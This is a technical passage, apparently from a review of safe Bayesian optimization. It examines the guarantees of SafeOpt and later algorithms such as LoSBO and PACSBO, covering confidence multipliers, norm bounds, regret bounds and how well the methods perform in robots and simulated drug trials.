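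The pattern was the same as with the films. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. Their average responses were almost the same, and both were clearly higher than GP-UCB's. SafeOpt therefore had little advantage over SAFE-UCB on the real data, and the evidence for its expanders comes mainly from the artificial functions. The kernel in the rat test also came from recorded stimulations, so the algorithms started with information about how quickly the response changes from one configuration to the next. In a first session with a new patient, that information would have to come from earlier patients.

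## What exactly do the guarantees promise?

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees both safety and convergence. With high probability, every trial is safe, and after enough rounds the recommended setting is nearly as good as the best one a safe search can reach. Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown function, and the second also requires an exact definition of what a safe search can reach.

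### The reachable optimum

Measurements are noisy, so an algorithm can learn $f$ only to within some error $\epsilon$. For a set $S$ of safe settings, Sui and colleagues define the one-step reachability operator

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \big\{\, x \in D \ :\ f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S \,\big\}.$$

It adds every setting that the Lipschitz condition would certify once the algorithm knew $f$ to within $\epsilon$ on all of $S$. Applying the operator again adds the settings that are two steps away, and so on. On a finite list of settings the growth eventually stops. The final set is the closure $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, and the reachable optimum is the best value in it:

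$$f^*_\epsilon = \max_{x \in \bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x).$$

The definition uses the true $f$, so nobody can compute this value during a search. It serves as the benchmark for judging the result.

This example uses the six settings from the SafeOpt run above, with threshold 0, $L = 1$ and setting 2 as the seed, and assumes that the true values at settings 1 to 4 are 0.7, 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first application adds settings 1 and 3, because $1.5 - 0.1 - 1 = 0.4$. The second adds setting 4, because $1.8 - 0.1 - 1 = 0.7$. The third adds nothing, so the reachable optimum is 1.8. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the seed cannot certify even its neighbours, since $1.5 - 0.6 - 1 = -0.1$, and the reachable optimum drops to 1.5. A large $\epsilon$ therefore lowers the reachable optimum, and it also lets the recommendation fall short of that optimum by up to $\epsilon$.

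No algorithm that learns $f$ only to within $\epsilon$ can certify a setting outside this closure if it relies only on the Lipschitz condition for untried settings. Consider a second function that lies at most $\epsilon$ below $f$ inside the closure, is at least $h$ at every seed, and decreases at slope $L$ outside the closure. It satisfies the same Lipschitz condition, and the algorithm cannot distinguish it from $f$. But it is below the threshold at every setting outside the closure, because the operator would otherwise have added that setting, so certifying any such setting would be unsafe on the second function.

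A different smoothness assumption gives a different reachable set. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a limit that follows from the RKHS norm bound $B$ and the kernel:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, the largest possible drop is $0.89B$ over one unit and $1.31B$ over two, and it never exceeds $1.41B$. The same norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant of $B$, which would allow drops of $B$ and $2B$ over those distances. An algorithm that uses the kernel limit can therefore certify settings further from the ones already known.

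### The 2015 theorem

Sui and colleagues assume that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an RKHS norm of at most $B$, that there is at least one seed, and that all seeds are safe. The noise must average zero whatever has happened before, and it must never exceed a known limit. If the algorithm uses a suitable confidence scaling $\beta_t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ both of these statements hold:

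$$f(x_t) \ge h \ \text{ for all } t \ge 1, \qquad f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\epsilon - \epsilon \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the recommended setting, and $t^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1 + \sigma_n^{-2})}.$$

The term $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that would be reachable if the algorithm could learn $f$ exactly. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\beta^2$, as noted earlier.)

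The information gain $\gamma_t$ is measured as mutual information. For a set $A$ of tried settings with kernel table $\mathbf{K}_A$,

$$\gamma_t = \max_{|A| \le t} \tfrac12 \ln\det\big(\mathbf{I} + \sigma_n^{-2}\,\mathbf{K}_A\big).$$

A trial at $x_t$ adds $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\sigma_n^2)$ to the information gain. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the first trial adds 2.31. Repeating it adds only 0.34, because little uncertainty is left at that setting.

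With a kernel such as the squared exponential, every function on a finite list of settings has a finite norm, so some $B$ always satisfies the norm condition. The difficulty is that the user has to know such a $B$.

### How the proof works

Berkenkamp and colleagues give a full proof for a version with several constraints. The proof starts by assuming that the confidence intervals contain the true function at every setting in every round, which the choice of $\beta_t$ ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rest of the argument is deterministic.

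Safety follows by induction. The seeds are safe by assumption. If every setting in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, the chain of inequalities given earlier shows that every setting the certification rule admits to $S_t$ has a value of at least $h$. So every later safe set contains only safe settings.

For convergence, consider a stretch of rounds in which the safe set does not grow. The expanders and maximizers can only lose members during this time, and SafeOpt always tries the one with the widest interval. Each trial of a setting with a wide interval yields a lot of information, but the total information cannot exceed $\gamma_t$, so wide intervals cannot persist. If the stretch began in round $t_0$, the widest remaining interval satisfies

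$$(t - t_0)\; w_t(x_t)^2 \ \le\ C_1\,\gamma_t\,\beta_t^2.$$

After enough rounds, the interval of every expander and maximizer is at most $\epsilon$ wide.

Suppose that some setting in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ is still uncertified. Then some uncertified setting $x$ and certified setting $x'$ satisfy $f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h$. The upper limit at $x'$ is at least $f(x')$, so $x'$ is an expander and its interval is at most $\epsilon$ wide. Its lower limit is therefore at least $f(x') - \epsilon$, which is enough to certify $x$. This contradicts the assumption that the safe set had stopped growing. So by the end of a long enough stretch, SafeOpt has either certified a new setting or already covered all of $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$.

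The safe set never extends beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so it can grow at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ times, and the proof allows a full stretch of rounds for each expansion. At the end, the best setting in the safe set is a maximizer with an interval no wider than $\epsilon$, so its lower limit is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The recommended setting has a lower limit at least as high.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove safety for a simpler version that drops the Lipschitz constant and certifies a setting as safe when the GP's lower limit there is above the threshold. They note that full exploration of the reachable set is difficult to prove for this version. Sui and colleagues can prove convergence if the algorithm accepts either this certificate or the Lipschitz one, but the formula for $t^*$ then uses the number of all settings in $D$ instead of the number of reachable ones.

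### Three formulas for the confidence scaling

The 2015 theorem takes its scaling from Srinivas and colleagues:

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

With a norm bound of $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this multiplier is 136 in the first round. The GP's interval then runs from −136 to 136, even though the norm bound alone confines the function to values between −1 and 1.

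According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now mostly use a bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

This is the multiplier itself, without an outer square root. The constant $R$ limits the spread of the noise, and for normal noise it is the standard deviation. The newer bound covers all sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but it requires the GP to use a noise variance of at least 1, however small the real noise is. The 2015 theorem requires bounded noise, so strictly it does not cover normal noise, even though the GP model assumes it.

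Fiedler and colleagues prefer a formula that uses the information in the actual trials, where the other two use the most that any trials could give. For a GP noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ of at most 1, it is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\ln\det\big(\mathbf{I} + \sigma_n^{-2}\,\mathbf{K}_t\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

A computer can evaluate this bound directly in every round. Fiedler and colleagues note that a bound at least as good follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis, published three years before SafeOpt, and that machine learning researchers have rarely used it.

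The table compares the three formulas after one trial in the same example. The last column gives the uncertainty at the setting just tried.

| Formula | GP noise variance | Multiplier | Interval at the tried setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 theorem | 0.01 | at least 186 | at least ±18.5 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1 | 1.29 | ±0.92 |
| Based on the actual trials | 0.01 | 4.26 | ±0.42 |

With the first formula, SafeOpt would not certify any points as safe beyond its seeds for a very long time. Most users have replaced the formulas with a fixed multiplier such as 2 or 3, so the theorem no longer applies.

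### What the probability refers to

The $\delta$ in the theorem bounds the probability that anything goes wrong in the whole run, however long it lasts. The function is fixed, so the only randomness is in the noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could even have chosen the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound. If an engineer repeats the entire search 1,000 times on the same machine with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at least 950 of the runs will contain no unsafe trial. This holds for every machine that meets the assumptions.

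In a Bayesian reading, the function is also random, drawn from the GP prior, and $\delta$ is an average over functions as well as noise. This is a weaker promise to the owner of one particular machine. A 5 percent failure rate could mean that one machine in twenty fails in every run while the others never fail. In return, the Bayesian version needs no norm bound and allows a moderate multiplier. For a reward and a constraint on a finite list of settings,

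$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2\,|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}\right)}.$$

With 100 settings and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 4.2 in round 1 and 6.0 in round 100. The factor $t^2$ gives each later round a smaller share of the total risk, so that the shares add up to $\delta$ over an unlimited number of rounds.

A fixed multiplier gives neither guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues say it roughly limits the failure probability per iteration. With a multiplier of 2, a setting whose lower limit is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe under the model. These risks accumulate over a run, and the total depends on how many trials are close to the edge of the safe set, which the multiplier alone does not determine.

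### How many trials the theorem requires

Let the noise standard deviation be 0.1, the accuracy $\epsilon$ also 0.1, and the number of reachable settings 100. Then $C_1 = 8/\ln 101 \approx 1.73$, and

$$t^* \ \ge\ \frac{1.73 \times 101}{0.01}\,\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*} \ \approx\ 17{,}500\;\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}.$$

Sui and colleagues ran their algorithm for 100 to 300 rounds, and the quadrotor made 30 flights. Even with $\beta = 2$, which is too small for the theorem to apply, and $\gamma = 2.31$, its value for a single trial, $t^*$ would be about 160,000. With the 2015 formula for $\beta_t$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it would be nearly 800 billion, even with $\gamma$ still fixed at 2.31.

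A much cruder method, which uses no GP and measures each certified setting 49 times, needs far fewer trials than the bound on $t^*$. If the noise is normal, the 100 averages are all within 0.05 of the true values with 95 percent probability. Each interval is then 0.1 wide, and the same certification rule gives the same guarantee after at most 4,900 trials. The bound therefore provides no evidence that the GP saves trials, and any such evidence has to come from experiments.

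Much of the excess comes from the count of reachable settings. The proof allows for the safe set growing by only one setting at a time, with many rounds before each addition, but in practice one trial often certifies many neighbours at once. Making the grid ten times finer along each of two parameters multiplies the count by about 100, even though the machine hasn't changed. On a continuous range the count is infinite. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which defines its own version of the reachable set, likewise limits its convergence guarantee to finite safe sets.

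$t^*$ is useful because it is finite, but it is a poor guide for planning a budget. For a finite list of settings, $\gamma_t$ grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, so $t^*$ exists for every kernel, and SafeOpt cannot stall forever at a poor setting as SAFE-UCB can. In the formula, halving $\epsilon$ makes $t^*$ at least four times as large, and a kernel that allows rougher functions also increases it because $\gamma_t$ is larger. To decide when to stop, a user can check the interval widths, as described earlier. The safety guarantee applies from the first round and does not depend on $t^*$.

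### Convergence is not low regret

The theorem limits simple regret, the shortfall of the final recommendation. It does not limit cumulative regret, the shortfall summed over all trials, except by keeping every trial at or above $h$. The final setting matters most to an engineer who tunes a machine once and then runs it for years. Cumulative regret also matters in a clinical study where each trial is a dose given to a different patient, because patients who receive a safe but useless dose miss out on effective treatment.

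SafeOpt can do badly by the cumulative measure, because trying settings at the edge of the safe set often means accepting poor performance. The first algorithm with a proven limit on cumulative regret was SGP-UCB, which Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis presented in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. As described above, it tries random seeds for $T'$ rounds and then applies GP-UCB among the settings whose lower safety limit is above the threshold. Its regret satisfies

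$$R_T \ \le\ b\,T' + \beta_T\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\gamma_T}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$ for large enough $T$, where $b$ is the largest difference between any two values of $f$. The second term is the usual one for GP-UCB. The first is the cost of learning the constraint.

The analysis assumes that $f$ and the safety function $g$ are draws from known GPs, so its probabilities are Bayesian. It does not require a Lipschitz constant. It compares the algorithm with the best setting anywhere in $D$ where $g$ is at least $\epsilon$ above the threshold, even if no chain of safe steps leads there from the seed.

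This stronger benchmark needs a much richer seed set. If $g$ is linear in two parameters, two seeds in different directions determine it everywhere, so the algorithm can certify distant settings without approaching them step by step. A cubic function of four parameters needs at least 35 suitable seeds. A squared exponential kernel has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the proof has to approximate it with a finite number of them, and that number grows quickly with the number of parameters.

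The seeds must also be well spread out. The length of the first phase is at least

$$T' \ge \frac{8\,\sigma_n^2\,\beta_T^2}{\lambda_{\min}\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how thoroughly the seeds cover every direction in which $g$ can vary. For a linear constraint with $\sigma_n = \epsilon = 0.1$, seeds at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give $T' = 16\beta_T^2$. Moving them in to $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ raises this to $1{,}600\beta_T^2$. Known safe settings usually lie close together, so the second case is more typical of a real machine.

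The paper's experiments show the same dependence. They used 100 random settings with two parameters and runs of 500 rounds. With a large seed set, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both the SafeOpt version for several constraints and StageOpt, which expands first and optimizes afterwards, but it did poorly with a small seed set. A variant with no first phase had almost linear regret because it never expanded its safe set properly. Instead of using the $T'$ from the theorem, the experiments ended the first phase when the safe set had stopped growing for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. The paper acknowledges that loose constants make the guarantees of all these algorithms hard to compare.

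The margin $\epsilon$ in the benchmark has a counterpart in earlier work by the same authors. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) proves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the best safe setting clears the limit by a known positive gap. A smaller gap requires a longer exploration phase.

### Low regret with a safety dial

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) obtains low regret without a rich seed set by assuming that the safety function is monotone in one parameter. In a trial that combines two drugs, for example, toxicity rises with the dose $s$ of the first drug, whatever the dose $x$ of the second. Toxicity must stay at or below a limit, and $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$. Efficacy need not be monotone in either dose.

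For each $x$, the safe doses then form an unbroken range starting at zero, and the algorithm, M-SafeOpt, only has to find its upper end. It can also estimate how much efficacy could be gained beyond the doses certified so far. If even an optimistic estimate of the efficacy reachable at $x$ is below what another combination already guarantees, the algorithm drops that $x$ from the search. SafeOpt has no such estimate. Losalka and Scarlett argue that, without structure of this kind, it seems unavoidable that a safe algorithm explores the whole reachable set, since the best setting could be anywhere in it.

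Their regret bound is

$$R_T = O\!\left(\Big(1 + \frac{L_f}{L_g'}\Big)\sum_{q \in \{f,\,g\}} \beta_T^{(q)}\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T^{(q)}}\right),$$

where the sum has one term for efficacy $f$ and one for toxicity $g$, $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which efficacy can rise with $s$, and $L_g'$ is the slowest rate at which toxicity can. The comparison is with the best safe setting overall, because every $x$ has a safe starting point.

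The ratio of the two rates reflects a real difficulty. Suppose toxicity is almost flat over a wide range of doses and lies slightly below the limit, by $\eta$. Determining whether a dose is just below or just above the limit takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\eta^2$, so a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. If efficacy keeps rising over that range, the algorithm incurs regret in all those trials. Losalka and Scarlett conclude that no meaningful regret bound is possible in their setting without assumptions similar to these two rates.

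In a simulated two-drug trial and on artificial functions, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell steadily, while the SafeOpt version for several constraints kept returning to poor settings near the boundary. The two algorithms behaved similarly in a pendulum task. M-SafeOpt sampled no unsafe settings in the two-drug simulation or on the two-parameter artificial function. But those evaluations were noise-free, and the experiments used a fixed multiplier of 3, so they do not test the probability in the theorem.

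The kernel determines whether the bound grows more slowly than $T$. For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ parameters, $\gamma_T$ grows like $\ln^{d+1} T$, which is slow enough. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, $\gamma_T$ grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}\ln T$, and with the Chowdhury–Gopalan scaling the bound grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\nu > d/2$. The common choice $\nu = 5/2$ therefore meets this condition for up to four parameters. More recent confidence bounds remove this restriction.

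The theory is more advanced for searches without safety constraints. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that the regret of GP-UCB grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for functions drawn from a GP with a sufficiently smooth Matérn kernel. The proof relies on GP-UCB's trials concentrating as the search proceeds, so it is unlikely to carry over directly to SafeOpt, which has to keep spreading its trials along the edge of the safe set.

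### What the guarantees leave out

SafeOpt's theorem does not guarantee finding the global optimum, because its benchmark $f^*_\epsilon$ excludes any setting beyond an unsafe gap, even one that is far better. Later methods that can cross such gaps need additional assumptions or equipment.

The theorem also doesn't restrict how bad a failure can be. It allows a fraction $\delta$ of runs to go wrong, and these runs may contain one slightly unsafe trial or hundreds of disastrous ones. If the lower limit at some setting is too high by $a$, the settings it certifies can be up to $a$ below the threshold. Because SafeOpt never lowers a limit, it will keep treating those settings as safe even after a bad measurement. A user for whom one severe failure would be ruinous needs separate protection, such as an emergency stop.

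$\delta$ does not include the risk that the assumptions are false. If a user sets $\delta = 0.001$ but guesses the norm bound, the risk of failure depends mostly on the guess. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore concludes that nobody can currently guarantee that these algorithms will be safe on a real system as long as their safety rests on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm.

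## Do the guarantees survive in real implementations?

The safety guarantees do not apply to most published implementations, because the multiplier $\beta_t$ they use does not come from the theorem. The proved formulas for $\beta_t$ tend to give intervals too wide to be useful, so every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a heuristic instead, typically a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for a quadrotor. GoSafe, a later algorithm for robots, used 3, and its successor GoSafeOpt used 4.

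The implementations can still be safe. The quadrotor, for example, made its 30 flights without a violation. But a user with a new machine cannot find the right constant by experiment, because only an unsafe trial would show that a constant is too small.

### Failures with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 under favourable conditions, with a GP that had the correct kernel and length scale. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted the GP, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the interval everywhere. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function failed this check.

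The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average, so for most functions the interval must have held nearly always or failed nearly always. The experiment's design may explain part of this. According to the paper, all measurements came from between 0 and 1, but the check covered the whole range. Far from any measurement, the interval runs from −2 to 2, and a function that goes outside those limits there fails the check regardless of the noise. The test may therefore overstate how often the interval fails close to the data, where SafeOpt works.

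A second experiment ran SafeOpt itself, with a valid Lipschitz constant. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs from random safe seeds included an unsafe trial. The average across the 100 functions was 3.95 percent. The worst case matters because the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every function that meets its assumptions.

### A valid multiplier and a wrong norm bound

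Fiedler and colleagues then ran Real-β-SafeOpt, their version of SafeOpt with the formula that computes $\beta_t$ from the actual trials. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the norm bound set to the true norm of 10, none of 10,000 runs on the same function had an unsafe trial. The formula adds a noise term to the norm bound, so $\beta_t$ was always above 10, more than five times the constant it replaced. When they set the norm bound to 2.5 instead, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs had an unsafe trial, while $\delta = 0.01$ allows about 100.

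The table gives the results for all 100 functions. Final performance is scaled so that a recommended setting at the safety threshold scores 0 percent and one at the function's maximum scores 100 percent.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
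| Formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1 percent, but the rate on one function is 13 times that limit. A developer who tested this setting on many random functions and looked only at the average would have approved it.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the constant is not a substitute for the formula. If a user finds a good constant by trial and error, the unsafe trials happen during tuning instead. A constant picked from experience makes the search cautious but does not guarantee its safety. They conclude that the successful applications of SafeOpt show this kind of caution rather than hard safety.

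### Why the norm is hard to bound

There are many formulas for the RKHS norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. For kernels such as the squared exponential, the norm can be written as a sum over the frequencies in the function, with high frequencies counting far more than low ones. For a long ripple of fixed height and a kernel with length scale 1, raising the ripple's frequency from 2 to 4 radians per unit doubles its steepest slope but multiplies its norm by about 20. A modest error about how quickly performance varies can therefore cause a very large error in the norm. The norm also changes with the length scale, so a bound that is valid for one kernel may be wrong for another.

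Measurements alone cannot supply an upper bound on the norm either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that finite data generally give only a lower bound, the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured points. This value is computable, but the true norm could be far larger.

Choosing a very high norm bound to be safe stalls the search. In the one-gain example from the beginning, a trial at gain 1 gave a score of 1.5, the threshold was 0, and the standard deviation at gain 1 after that trial was 0.30. Any multiplier above about 4.5 puts the GP's lower limit there below the threshold. With a norm bound of 20, even without the noise term in the formula, SafeOpt would need 18 trials at the seed with an average score of 1.5 to raise the lower limit above the threshold and begin certifying the nearest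 neighbours.

In the table, 30 percent of runs never got started with the correct bound, and 68 percent never did when the bound was twice the true norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives an example in which the bound was five times the true norm and the algorithm could not certify any setting as safe. A user who wants to be cautious also has no way to tell whether a cautious bound is 20 or 2,000.

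### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues responded with Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), which takes the GP out of the safety decision. It needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. After a trial at $x_{t-1}$ gives the measurement $y_{t-1}$, the new safe set is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \big\{\, x \in D \ :\ y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h \,\big\}.$$

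If the threshold is 0, $L = 1$ and $E = 0.1$, a measurement of 1.5 at gain 1 certifies every gain up to 2.4.

The safety proof is again by induction. The seeds are safe by assumption, and for every newly certified setting

$$f(x) \ \ge\ f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ \ge\ y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ \ge\ h.$$

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the noise is at most $E$, and the third is the certification rule. None of these steps is probabilistic, so if both limits are correct, every trial in every run is safe.

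The GP still determines the expanders, the maximizers and the next trial, but a bad model can now only slow the search. Users can therefore change $\beta_t$ or the length scale freely, even during a run. LoSBO needs no assumptions beyond those of the 2015 theorem, and its safety proof does not need the norm bound.

LoSBO's guarantee depends on the noise staying within the limit $E$. SafeOpt's GP averages repeated measurements, but LoSBO certifies settings from single ones, so the highest measurement at a setting determines how far the safe set extends. If a faulty sensor produces an error that exceeds $E$ by 0.3, LoSBO may certify settings whose true values are up to 0.3 below the safety threshold, and it never removes them. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no finite $E$ makes the guarantee completely certain.

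Fiedler and colleagues also discuss false alarms. When $E$ equals the true noise limit, a certified setting may lie exactly at the threshold $h$, so noise may push its measurement below $h$ and trigger an emergency stop. Making $E$ twice the noise limit keeps the measurements above $h$ too. This satisfies the stricter definition of safety, which applies to the noisy outcome.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's convergence guarantee. In SafeOpt's proof, enough trials at an expander raise its lower confidence limit until a neighbouring point can be certified as safe. LoSBO does not use the GP interval to certify safety, so this step of the proof fails. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are unusual functions that LoSBO would not explore properly, though they found none in their experiments.

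The other difficulty is finding $L$, because estimating it on the machine requires trials that are already safe. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also usually unknown, and Stenger and colleagues call finding an upper bound on the constant "not trivial". The objection is fair, but $L$ is at least a slope in units that engineers use, such as score per unit of gain, so people who know the machine can argue about whether a value is plausible. Stenger and colleagues report one application, in which Menn and co-workers used the Lipschitz rule to tune a car's lateral controller.

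### How LoSBO performed

The benchmark used 100 random functions of one parameter, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each function. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, and LoSBO used $E = 0.02$ and $\beta = 2$. On the functions from the table, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, and only 0.018 percent of its runs never got started. Its final performance was 90.9 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for Real-β-SafeOpt, even with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the difference to the small multiplier, which makes LoSBO explore more aggressively. On rougher functions from a Matérn kernel, both algorithms did slightly worse, and LoSBO still performed better.

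They also gave the GP wrong settings. With a length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe. The paper gives the failure rate as 12.57 percent of all runs, but also as 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function's failure rate cannot be below the average, but both are far above the permitted 1 percent. A length scale five times too short slowed both algorithms. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference as long as the length scale was right.

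LoSBO's perfect safety record follows from its proof and does not show whether users can meet the proof's assumptions. The experimenters calculated $L$ from the true function and added a 10 percent margin, and the noise never exceeded its limit. They reported no test in which $L$ was too small. They also placed each seed in the same connected safe region as the function's maximum, so the search never had to cross an unsafe gap to reach it.

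Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of settings. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside balls of settings known to be safe. Each measurement $y$ gives a safe ball of radius $(y - E - h)/L$ around the setting tried. The algorithm runs a standard local search for the highest upper confidence bound inside each ball, then takes the best result. It has no expanders, so it could get stuck in the same way as SAFE-UCB. In tests with one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with 2, 6 and 10 parameters, but there they compared it only with random search, a weak baseline.

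### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers kept the GP intervals and tried to learn the norm during the search. PACSBO, the algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues, generates $q$ random functions $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_q$ that fit the measurements so far. Each is a finite sum of kernel bumps with random weights, so its norm is easy to compute. The norm bound $B$ must then satisfy

$$B \ \ge\ \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q \|\rho_j\|_k + \big(\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min}\big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

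where $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest norms that the random functions can have. The second term allows for the error in estimating an average from $q$ draws. In examples with a true norm of 1, the required bound fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

PACSBO thus replaces a known norm bound with the assumption that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of such random functions. Nobody can check this assumption without knowing the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail, especially if the function is very rough, there are few measurements and the range for the random weights is too narrow. They proved that the bound holds under this assumption but left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

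*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplied the safety proof a year later and changed the assumption. It treats the true norm and the norms of the random functions as independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of 1,000 random norms, so a value near the top will probably exceed it. With the paper's settings, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms as outliers, and there is still 99 percent confidence that the bound holds with at least 90 percent probability. Combined with $\delta = 0.01$ for the measurement noise, the theorem guarantees a safe run with only about 89 percent probability.

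The algorithm did better than that in tests. It underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 artificial functions, and it tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm keeps upright, over 30 trials without a violation. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. This helps because the function often changes fastest where the system becomes unstable, and the search does not need to go there. In six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, the algorithm stayed safe and improved performance. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its norm bound was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the bound was high.

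The paper acknowledges the drawback that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". Instead of guessing the norm, the user chooses how many kernel bumps the random functions have and how large their weights can be. The guarantee then depends on whether the real machine's behavior resembles those functions.

Wenzel and colleagues don't use random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, compute the smallest possible norm each time, and extrapolate to the value that these norms approach. Their theory for the extrapolation assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also needs noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere, which suits a function that a computer can evaluate but not a machine with unknown limits. It covers Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential. Within these limits, Wenzel and colleagues say the method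 applies to a broad range of practical functions and removes a major obstacle to using learning-based control in practice.

### Sampling the noise or the whole function

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps the known norm and replaces the assumption about noise. Instead of sub-Gaussian noise, it only requires that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails or vary with the setting. In each round it draws a batch of samples and uses the largest absolute value as the noise limit $\bar\epsilon_t$. With one function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in round 200. The multiplier is

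$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_t}{\eta}\,\big(\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2\big)},$$

where $\eta$ is the GP's noise variance and $\lambda_t$ is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel and the trials. Each round adds another term to the sum, so the multiplier grows roughly with $\sqrt t$, and the paper does not establish in general that the search finishes in finite time. Its theorem states safety for the whole run with 90 percent probability in these settings, but the proof bounds the 10 percent risk for each round separately.

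In one test with heavy-tailed noise, the new method stayed safe while the standard intervals led to violations. However, the standard method was given a noise scale of 0.00001, when the actual scale was one fifth of the parameter value. Because that assumption was badly wrong, the test doesn't show how the standard method would have performed with a reasonable noise estimate. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm, the new method completed 200 trials without a violation.

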